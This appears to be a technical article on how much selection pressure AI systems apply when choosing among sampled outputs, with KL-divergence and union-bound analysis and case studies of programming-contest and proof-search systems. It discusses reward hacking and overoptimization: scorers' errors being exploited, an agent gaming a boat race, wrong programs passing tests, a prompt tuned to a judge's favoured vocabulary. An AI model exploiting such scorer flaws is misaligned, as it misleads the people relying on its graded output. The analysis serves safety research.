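# How much selection pressure deployed AI products apply at inference

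## Selection among samples and how its strength is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To produce an answer, a computer draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete, a process called sampling. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different answers, so developers can have a system generate several, compare them and return one. This selection happens at inference, when the finished model serves requests, and it does not change the model.

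Choosing among several samples usually gives the user a better answer. It also shifts the output away from what a single sample would have given, and the size of that shift is the selection pressure. Keeping the better of two drafts returns something close to the model's ordinary output, while keeping the top scorer among a million may return something the model almost never writes. If the score is faulty, that draft may have ranked first because of the fault.

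### Methods of selection

Each complete attempt at a request is a candidate, and whatever chooses among them is the selector. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tests several models on arithmetic questions like the following. A farm collects 16 eggs, keeps 7 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does it earn? The right answer is $18. Suppose a model answers $18 in 50% of its samples, $32 (the price of all 16 eggs) in 30% and $14 (the price of the eggs kept) in 20%. Four samples are $18, $32, $18 and $14, and the $32 answer happens to be the longest and most polished.

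Best-of-n draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. If the reward model favors polished answers and scores four candidates 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, best-of-4 returns the second, which scored 0.9. A milder variant, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate at random with odds that rise with its score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe it as adjustable between a uniform random pick among the candidates and ordinary best-of-n.

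Consensus, also known as majority voting or self-consistency, ignores the reasoning and picks the most common final answer. Here $18 wins with two votes. Wang and colleagues introduced the method with 40 samples per question. On a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It needs no scoring model or extra training. Because a program must be able to check whether final answers are equal, the method suits numbers and multiple choice but not essays.

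A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. It can be exact, like a proof checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, or fallible, like a suite of software tests or a trained model. In the egg example, a verifier that compares candidates with the right answer accepts both $18 candidates, while a cruder one that checks only whether the earnings are an even number of dollars no greater than $32 accepts all four. A person who reads the candidates and picks one is also a selector.

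Pass@k often appears beside these methods, but it involves no selection. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not the system can identify it. For the egg question, pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, even though best-of-4 returned a wrong answer. In practice, pass@k can be much higher than the accuracy achieved by selection. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on competition mathematics. Its pass@k rose from 15.8% with one attempt to 59.8% with 64. In a companion run, where the training data also included worked solutions, consensus raised accuracy only from 21.9% to 23.9% over the same range. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the term "identifiability gap" for the difference between pass@k and selection accuracy, which reflects correct answers that a model can produce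 but a system cannot pick out.

Many products use parallel reasoning, which is looser than the methods above. The system runs several lines of reasoning on one request at once, then either chooses one of the resulting answers or has a model write a new answer from all of them.

### Imitation and optimization

A language model learns by imitating text, and later training adjusts how likely it is to give each answer. This process tends to make strange answers improbable, so a single sample is rarely strange. Best-of-n sampling draws many samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes this as a Monte Carlo search, or search by random trial, for an output with a high reward. The search selects whichever answer the scorer rates highest, which can be one it overrates by mistake.

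The concern predates language models. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to hit one bonus and never finished the race. No human player it might have imitated would have played that way. Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect in language models to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value, and so overpays.

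Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. The highest of 64 scores is then, on average, about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean score. Half of that lead is error, so the user gets a better answer than a single sample would give, but only by half as much as the score suggests. Adding more candidates continues to improve the answer.

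The problem gets worse when the scorer makes rare, large errors. These errors hardly matter among ordinary candidates, but they may account for most of the top-scoring few in a large pool. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the failure of best-of-n to reward-model errors at this tail of the distribution. The result is the Goodhart effect, or overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the score used for selection keeps rising. The turning point is the number of candidates at which quality begins to fall. Others had often noticed the effect before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same drift toward overrated candidates in models that control robots.

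Selecting with an imperfect score does not always lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, which allows four curves: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, steady decline, and decline followed by recovery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest harmless case. A scorer that is off by the same constant on every answer still ranks them perfectly, so no amount of selection does damage. Whether selection hurts therefore depends on where the scorer's errors lie and how strongly selection pushes toward them. The strength of selection can be calculated without knowing anything about the scorer.

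### KL divergence and the expected maximum

The usual measure of reach is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs after selection and the model's own outputs. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the outputs that the system returns, and it is measured in nats. At zero nats, selection changes nothing; at one nat, it has made a typical returned output about 2.7 times as likely. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this number to measure "how much optimization we have done".

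For best-of-n the calculation takes only a few steps. Let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent samples falls below some value u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹: by n at the very top, and by almost nothing further down. The average logarithm of that factor over selected outputs is

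KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

A second measure is the selected candidate's expected lead over the average candidate, in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this lead is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A third measure is the win rate, the chance that the selected candidate outscores one fresh sample from the same model. The win rate cannot exceed n/(n+1), because the fresh sample is as likely as each of the n candidates to score highest.

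| Candidates (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 99.9999% |

Selection pressure grows much more slowly than the compute used for sampling. Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes a thousand times as much compute but adds only 6.9 nats, or 1.6 standard deviations. The expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to limit what any selection rule can gain. OpenAI therefore regards best-of-n as applying only a small amount of optimization. When the company trained models directly against a reward model with reinforcement learning, they typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall.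 Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per request to reach the same level.

The KL figures in the table are upper bounds. Researchers treated the formula as exact for years, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can overstate the divergence. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Even if the system always returns the better output, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula also overstates the divergence on real prompts when the model's answers vary little. For "What is the capital of France?", it already does so at around 20 samples. It is close to exact for long answers, where the same text almost never comes up twice.

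The divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues construct a case in which the highest-scoring output has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence levels off early, then climbs again near 10,000 samples, when that output starts to appear among them. Tests at small n could miss a scorer's worst error in the same way.

The scorer does not appear in the formula, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this to compare reward models at equal "optimization pressure". For the same reason, a figure in nats is a limited guide to harm. Wahi points out that a small divergence can concentrate probability on an exploit (an output that scores well because of a flaw in the scorer) if the exploit was already common, while a large one may favor outputs that the scorer rates accurately. Comparisons across methods also need care. OpenAI concluded that "not all nats are equal" after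 finding best-of-n more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning when the divergence is small.

### The union bound and quantilizers

An average over all outputs says little about one particular kind of bad output. For that there is a cruder and sturdier tool. Suppose that some type of output, such as an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model, has probability p in a single sample. A system can return an output of that type only if at least one of its n candidates belongs to it. The chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances:

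probability after selection ≤ n·p.

This is the union bound. It holds for every selector that returns one of its candidates unchanged, even one that picks the bad type whenever it can, and the samples need not be independent. An exploit that occurs once in a million samples can appear in at most about 1 in 15,600 answers under best-of-64, and in at most 1 in 1,000 under best-of-1,000. With a million independent candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the exploit, and a scorer that ranks the exploit highest will then select it.

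The bound describes the worst case. If the scorer reliably ranks the bad type below everything else, the system returns it only when all n candidates are bad, so its probability drops from p to pⁿ. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this step in one of its proofs. Best-of-4 can therefore return a fault that occurs in 10% of samples anywhere from 0.01% to 34% of the time, depending on how the scorer ranks it.

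Measuring p is difficult in practice when a behavior is rare. To find a behavior that occurs once in a million samples, a developer has to draw something like a million samples and recognize the behavior when it appears. The relevant p is also that of the deployed model, since training can make a behavior common that was once practically out of reach, as Wahi notes. If a developer has already trained the model against the same reward model that now selects among its samples, exploits of that reward model may no longer be rare.

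The safety literature contains a bound closely related to the union bound. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer as a substitute for agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% therefore causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much, however badly the score misjudges that harm.

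A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same guarantee as best-of-n, because best-of-n raises no output's probability by more than a factor of n. The divergence bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give the same factor in their limiting case. The two procedures also select similar outputs. For large n, the winner of best-of-n comes from the top 1/n of the model's distribution about 63% of the time. The quantilizer's divergence is exactly ln n, roughly one nat more than that of best-of-n. Best-of-4 is therefore a mild quantilizer, with Taylor's guarantee at a factor of 4, while the guarantee for best-of-1,000,000 is too weak to be very useful.

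Carey compared full optimizers, quantilizers and plain imitation on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, the full optimizer exploited the flaws in its score and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers, but clearly beat imitation in only one task. Carey's analysis also shows that the useful guarantee depends on a limit to how far the score can underestimate an action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a different objection: the fraction is "a knob to turn", and each turn seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. The same concern applies to increasing the number of candidates.

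### The strength of filters and votes

A pass/fail verifier behaves differently from a score, because among accepted candidates it has no preference. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's samples pass. A system that draws until one passes, or draws a fixed number and returns any that passed, gives the user a random sample from the passing part of the distribution. Every passing output becomes 1/p times as likely and every failing one disappears. The divergence is

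KL = ln(1/p),

and n does not enter into it. Beirami and colleagues derive this for a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat. A test that half of the samples pass applies 0.69 nats. A test that one in a hundred passes applies 4.6 nats, whether the system draws a hundred candidates or a million. Extra draws make it likelier that something passes at all. They do not push the answer further toward an extreme.

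This means filters apply much less selection pressure than their sample counts suggest, but on hard problems a fallible filter can still accept many wrong programs. If a correct program appears once in 1,000 samples, and a wrong program that passes the tests appears just as often, half of all accepted programs are wrong. That proportion depends on the tests and the model, and drawing more samples does not change it. Bay and Yearick stress that most verifiers in use have this limitation, because they use a finite test suite as a proxy for correctness.

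Systems often filter samples and then choose among those that pass. The selection pressures of the two stages add, so a filter with pass rate p followed by best-of-m among the survivors applies ln(1/p) nats plus at most ln m − (m−1)/m. If the second stage uses a learned score, overoptimization is again a risk, but only among candidates that passed the filter.

With enough votes, consensus also acts as a filter that accepts only the model's most common answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that if there are A possible answers and the most common one leads the runner-up by a margin γ, K votes return the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A−1)·e^(−Kγ²/2). For the egg question, with three answers and a margin of 0.2, 200 votes give a probability of at least 96%. In practice, according to Bay and Yearick, votes settle within a few dozen draws.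 Once they have settled, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the most common answer's share. This is again 0.69 nats for the egg question. If the leading answer has a share of only 5%, it is 3.0 nats, nearly the ceiling for best-of-64.

A vote can change the output a lot, but it applies a different kind of pressure from best-of-n. Best-of-n picks the sample with the highest score, and a scorer's rare errors collect among the highest scores. A vote favors the answer the model already gives most often, so an answer that appears once in a million samples has almost no chance of winning. In that respect, voting is closer to imitation with the rare answers filtered out than to optimization.

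Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If the model gave the wrong answer, $32, in half of its samples and the correct answer, $18, in 30%, more votes would make the wrong result more certain, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general, while pass@k would keep rising toward 100%. A vote's accuracy depends on whether the wrong answers agree as well as on the share of correct samples. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) describes a pool containing 12 wrong responses for which the expected accuracy of a vote is 20.5% if the wrong responses all agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

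### Where the measures fail

The KL formulas assume that candidates are independent draws from one model given one prompt. Separate runs on the same request nearly meet this assumption. Bay and Yearick found that attempts at the same problem were almost independent after accounting for the problem's difficulty. Candidates that share a plan, a long opening passage or a retrieved document are more alike. If a shared component accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance in their scores, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ρ at one half, 64 candidates give a lead of 1.66 standard deviations, which is less than 16 independent candidates would give.

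A better-known correction, from survey sampling, gives an effective number of samples of n/(1+(n−1)ρ). Bay and Yearick apply it to repeated attempts, so ρ is now the correlation in correctness between attempts. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective number never exceeds 10, however large n is. Bay and Yearick state that it describes how precisely n attempts measure a model's accuracy, so it should not replace n in the formulas for selection. The union bound still holds when attempts are correlated, but it becomes looser.

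Selection pressure is harder to measure when a model merges answers. If a model reads eight candidates and writes a ninth answer from them, the new answer need not match any of the eight, so the union bound doesn't apply. The new answer is a sample from the model under a different prompt, one that contains eight drafts. It may well be more moderate than any of them, and it may also combine their errors. Neither n nor KL divergence, computed as above, measures these effects. Splitting a task among parallel agents creates the opposite risk of overcounting. A hundred agents with a hundred separate jobs produce one candidate, and the selection pressure may be nil.

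The most serious gap concerns rounds that build on earlier rounds. A system that writes an answer in ten steps, keeping the best of four continuations at each step, draws only 40 pieces of text. Best-of-40 on complete answers would apply at most 2.7 nats of pressure, but the ten steps together can apply up to 6.4 nats. The cap on how much likelier an output can become also multiplies, from 4 for one step to 4¹⁰, about a million, for all ten. Beirami and colleagues observe that this kind of stepwise selection generally reaches similar results with a tenth as many candidates. Quantilizers have the same problem, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which they behave poorly.

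Even that arithmetic no longer applies when a system feeds results back. An agent that runs a test, reads the error message and revises its program is no longer sampling from the distribution in which p was measured. After four failures, it may easily find an exploit that no fresh attempt would contain. Information can also persist from one request to the next. Wahi reports a production system in which developers revised a prompt against a judge model, which grades another model's answers. With no change to the weights and no unusual number of samples, one revision that adopted vocabulary the judge graded highly raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

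### Three levels of deployment

Generating n candidates costs roughly n times as much as generating one, so the number a system draws depends a good deal on who pays. Default products are the free or standard versions of a chatbot, search page or coding tool, used without changing any settings. The provider pays for every extra candidate on every request. Premium settings are modes and tiers that a customer selects to have more computation used on a question, usually at a higher price or with a longer wait. Laboratories also run systems themselves for a programming contest, a mathematical problem or a benchmark. Outsiders see the result, often with a technical report, but cannot send requests to the system, and the laboratory may spend as much on a single problem as a product spends on thousands of users.

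The same model can operate at all three levels, so a candidate count from one level is not evidence about another. None of the levels includes selection during training. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 on its own best-of-n outputs, but a user of that model may still receive a single sample.

The levels also differ in how a rare fault would reach people. If an exploit again has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, a default product that answers a billion requests with the best of four candidates would be expected to show it to users at most 4,000 times, by the union bound, compared with about 1,000 times without selection. A laboratory that draws a million independent candidates for a single problem has a 63% chance of finding the exploit among them.

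## Mass sampling filtered by tests in programming contests

Laboratories have drawn up to a million candidate programs for a single programming-contest problem. A problem describes a task in words, often within a story, and gives one or more example tests, which pair sample inputs with correct outputs. Contestants submit programs to a server, which runs them on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether they passed. A system can easily discard many wrong programs by running them on the example tests, but limits and penalties on submissions keep it from submitting everything it generates. It therefore benefits from drawing many candidates and choosing carefully among them.

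### AlphaCode

DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced a research system that performed about as well as the median contestant. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. DeepMind trained its models on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the models generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts included random difficulty ratings and topic tags to make the programs more varied, so the baseline for measuring selection is the models' output across a mixture of prompts.

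A computer then ran every program on the example tests and discarded any that gave a wrong output. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. DeepMind allowed the system only ten submissions per problem.

To narrow the surviving programs to ten, the system grouped them by behavior. A separate model wrote new test inputs, without the correct outputs, and the system ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs. Programs that gave the same outputs on every input went into the same cluster. AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, beginning with the largest. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to behave alike. The procedure is a form of majority voting that compares programs by their outputs, since two correct programs rarely share the same text.

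DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten contests that the website Codeforces held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. The test simulated a live run on 7,500 of Google's AI chips. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average and made an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. With no limit on submissions, its average ranking improved only to the top 48.8%, with 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

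The solve rate rose with the number of samples. On a separate set of 117 problems, the largest model with clustering solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Without the filter, more samples did not help, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten generated on their own. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate stayed well below pass@k.

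### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Li and colleagues measured how often this happened in datasets that researchers use to grade code-writing systems. They took 50 problems that a smaller AlphaCode model had apparently solved and checked one passing program for each by hand. On their own dataset, which originally had about 12 tests per problem, 62% of the passing programs were wrong. The rate was 60% on APPS, an older collection of programming problems, and 30% on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks.

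They then generated more tests by altering existing inputs, kept only inputs on which 30 known correct solutions agreed, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. This raised the average to about 204 tests per problem and cut the share of wrong programs to 4%. Another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limits. This weakness does not affect the Codeforces rankings, because the site ran its own full tests.

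Drawing more samples can raise the false-positive rate across a set of problems, though not on any single problem. With a few samples, a system finds passing programs mostly for easy problems, where many of them are correct. With a million, it also finds passing programs for hard problems, and these are more likely to have passed by luck. Li and colleagues note that they had drawn fewer samples for APPS and HumanEval, which should have made the false-positive rates there look lower.

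AlphaCode's filter was much weaker than any of these test suites, because the problems came with fewer than two example tests on average. The runs without a submission limit show roughly how many wrong programs passed it. On one of the easiest problems, AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions before a correct one in one run and seven in another. The two runs used the same pool of samples and differed only in the order of the samples and the random choices in clustering. On another easy problem, AlphaCode made 359 wrong submissions before a correct one.

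### AlphaCode 2 and the strength of its filter

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor built on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model. It again generated up to a million programs per problem. The example tests and a compilation check removed about 95% of them, leaving 50,000 on average. The system grouped these by behavior and kept the ten largest clusters. A second Gemini model, trained to estimate the probability that a program was correct, then selected the highest-scoring program in each cluster for submission.

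AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of contestants, up from 46% for the original.

Filtering by tests applied fairly mild selection pressure, even with a million samples per problem. The pressure depends only on the pass rate, and a pass rate of 5% gives ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence with just over 50 samples, while taking the top scorer among a million would apply 12.8 nats.

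However, the 5% is an average over problems, so it understates the typical pressure. Suppose that 9.9% of programs pass on an easy problem and 0.1% on a hard one. The average pass rate is 5%, but the filter applies 2.3 nats to the first problem and 6.9 to the second, an average of 4.6. Pass rates on real problems are also uneven. The original AlphaCode's largest model had an average pass rate of 0.73%, which corresponds to 4.9 nats, but only a little over a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero, and on about 8% of them none of a million samples passed. If one program in 100,000 passes, a million samples yield about ten passing programs and the filter applies 11.5 nats, close to the figure for the best of a million.

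AlphaCode 2 used a learned estimate of quality only in its last step, which by the formula was the strongest. If the ten clusters had shared the 50,000 survivors equally, each would have contained 5,000 programs, and choosing the highest-scoring of 5,000 applies up to 7.5 nats. The filter adds 3.0 nats, and picking from a cluster that contains a tenth of the survivors adds 2.3. The total is 12.8 nats, the same ceiling as for choosing the best of a million programs. The total would be the same for clusters of other sizes, because picking a smaller cluster applies more pressure but leaves fewer programs for the scoring model to choose from.

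These figures measure changes in the programs' text, but the scoring model had little influence on what the programs did. Every program in a cluster had passed the example tests and given the same outputs on the generated inputs, so the model could only select for differences those runs had not revealed, such as speed or the handling of a rare case. An odd program that the model would have greatly overrated would usually have behaved differently from the rest, landed in a tiny cluster and been dropped before scoring. Using a learned score after this filtering is much safer than using it to choose from a million unfiltered programs.

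The contest's hidden tests also did part of the selecting. A system gets credit for a problem if any of its ten submissions passes them, so the 43% figure includes a strict final check that most users don't have. Without those tests, someone who needed a single program would have had to choose among the ten.

Neither AlphaCode system was a general consumer product. Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaCode 2 needed a lot of trial and error and was "too costly to operate at scale". It also relied heavily on filtering out obviously bad programs, which is difficult when a request comes without example tests.

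### OpenAI's systems at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks that earn points separately. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and o1 could run code while doing so.

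OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The system generated 10,000 programs per subtask (per problem, in the paper's account of the contest itself). The model wrote code to produce 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and the system clustered the programs by their outputs. It then ranked the programs using a learned score, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public example tests. A cluster's score was the average over its members, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that cluster. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

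Averaging reduces the harm from rare errors in the learned score, because one badly overrated program hardly changes the mean of a large cluster. It doesn't protect against those errors within the winning cluster, where the system submitted the top-ranked program. But as in AlphaCode 2, the programs in that cluster had all behaved alike on the generated inputs.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random programs from its pool would have scored 156 on average, while submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The pool therefore contained about 206 points more than random picks would earn, and the elaborate selection procedure recovered 57 of them, a little over a quarter. In simulated Codeforces contests, the simplest part of the procedure helped most. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's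 rating from 1807 to 2092, and the rest of the procedure raised it only to 2214.

OpenAI later ran o3, a successor trained with more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. The system drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. It did not cluster the samples or use a learned score, and it gave the model each problem whole. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold threshold of about 360.

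Choosing o3's 50 submissions from 1,024 programs only by how long the model ran on each takes the top 5%, like a quantilizer, so a typical submission carried about 3 nats of selection pressure. This is roughly the average strength of AlphaCode 2's filter, but the measure was much cruder, because a long run may mean that the model checked its program thoroughly or that it got stuck. o3 scored higher than o1-ioi, but it was also a much stronger model, so the higher score doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed.

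### The 2025 finals and the 2026 olympiad

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, gives credit only for programs that pass every hidden test. At the 2025 World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model generated candidates, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said in a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog that the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system solved 11 problems on its first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

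This was more impressive as selection than a high score after dozens of attempts, because the model chose correct solutions to 11 problems before they were run on the hidden tests. A learned judge had also replaced tests and clusters as the selector, and learned judges are the kind of selector most exposed to overoptimization. OpenAI did not disclose how many candidates the judge chose from, so the selection pressure is unknown.

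Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the system solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. Several agents proposed solutions, ran and tested them, and revised them based on all the attempts. Google did not say how many agents it used. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, distinguishes this system from the lighter version of Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers.

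Developers of open models continued to use many samples. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) split the 2025 olympiad's problems into separate subtasks, as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi, and reached gold with large-scale generation and selection. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that generated 40 programs per round on the same olympiad, for up to 50 rounds per subtask. Each round's prompt included the official verdicts on earlier submissions. On the 2025 ICPC problems, the system generated up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted them after some filtering. It solved 10 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. With that many submissions, the official tests mostly determine which program is selected, so the result is closer to pass@k than to the score of a system that picks its own answer.

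*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes an NVIDIA system that unofficially entered the 2026 olympiad while it was under way, following the contest's time and submission limits. For each problem, the system generated 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, and it submitted ten per round. In the first four rounds, it chose programs that differed as much as possible from one another, then added the judge's scores and three earlier solutions to the next round's prompt. In the last round, the model wrote code for each problem to generate test inputs and a script to score the programs' results on them, and the system submitted the ten programs with the highest scores. Choosing ten out of 1,000 this way applies about 4.6 nats of selection pressure to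 a typical submission.

The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Feedback from the judge probably accounted for much of this. On the 2025 problems, a similar system had scored 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. Because later rounds built on this feedback, we can't convert the total of 1,800 candidates per problem into a measure of selection pressure in nats.

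### Why hand-built selection shrank

| System and contest | Candidates | Selector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, Codeforces | Up to 1,000,000 per problem | Example tests, then cluster size | Top 54.3% on average |
| AlphaCode 2, Codeforces | Up to 1,000,000 per problem | Example tests, cluster size, then a scoring model | Better than 85% of contestants |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | Clusters ranked by tests and a learned score | 213 of 600 points |
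| o3, IOI 2024 problems | 1,024 per problem | Most computation used | 395.64 of 600 points |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Undisclosed | A reasoning model | 12 of 12 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, ICPC 2025 | Undisclosed | Agents that test and revise | 10 of 12 problems |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, IOI 2025 problems | Up to 2,000 per subtask | Rounds with official verdicts | Gold-medal level |
| NVIDIA's system, IOI 2026 | 1,800 per problem | Diversity, judge feedback, then a model-written score | 535.4 of 600 points |

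The simplest reason for the decline is that better models write correct programs more often. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. The same kind of filter also applies less pressure when more samples pass it. The average pass rate on example tests rose from 0.73% for AlphaCode's largest model to about 5% for AlphaCode 2, so the pressure fell from 4.9 nats to 3.0. The comparison is rough because the two systems faced different problems.

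Models also took over some of the work of the systems engineers had built around them. On problems where checking an answer was hard, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the faster solution. This check emerged in training without anyone designing it. OpenAI concluded that such behavior had made hand-built clustering and ranking unnecessary. The behavior also makes the sample count a less complete measure of selection, because a model that tests and discards three drafts within one long chain of thought before submitting a fourth counts as producing a single candidate, even though it has chosen among four programs.

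The hand-built procedures were also narrow. The one for o1-ioi depended on public example tests and on the olympiad's division of problems into subtasks. OpenAI could not use such methods when it tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of larger software projects without public tests.

Laboratories still use hand-built selection when they want the highest possible score from one attempt, as the 2026 olympiad shows. Ficek and colleagues accepted a weaker model to get more candidates. They stored its parameters at lower precision, which cut its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. The benefit of the larger final round is less clear. After the contest, five runs of the standard procedure, which generates 200 programs in every round, averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so that procedure could easily have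 produced the live score of 535.4.

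## Search against a proof checker in mathematics

A proof checker in mathematics is stricter than the tests used in programming contests, which let some wrong programs through. It rejects any formal proof with a gap, however convincing the proof looks. A lab can therefore search for as long as its budget allows without accepting flawed proofs, provided it has stated the right theorem.

### Lean as a selector

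Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Most authors build a proof out of tactics, small programs that each carry out one step, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a goal into cases. The tactics assemble a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that term. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model chose the tactics. Authors can leave a gap for later by typing "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it, so a finished proof must contain no "sorry".

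Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so it acts as a filter, and the selection pressure it applies depends on how rare valid proofs are among the model's attempts. If one attempt in a million yields a valid proof, returning that proof applies 13.8 nats of selection pressure, slightly more than taking the top scorer among a million. This much pressure means only that the theorem was hard for the model, because the millionth attempt has to pass the same check as the first. The same pressure applied with a learned score would be a reason to distrust the result.

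### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for Lean proofs one tactic at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to a single-player game. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. A proof network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input and outputs a set of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs.

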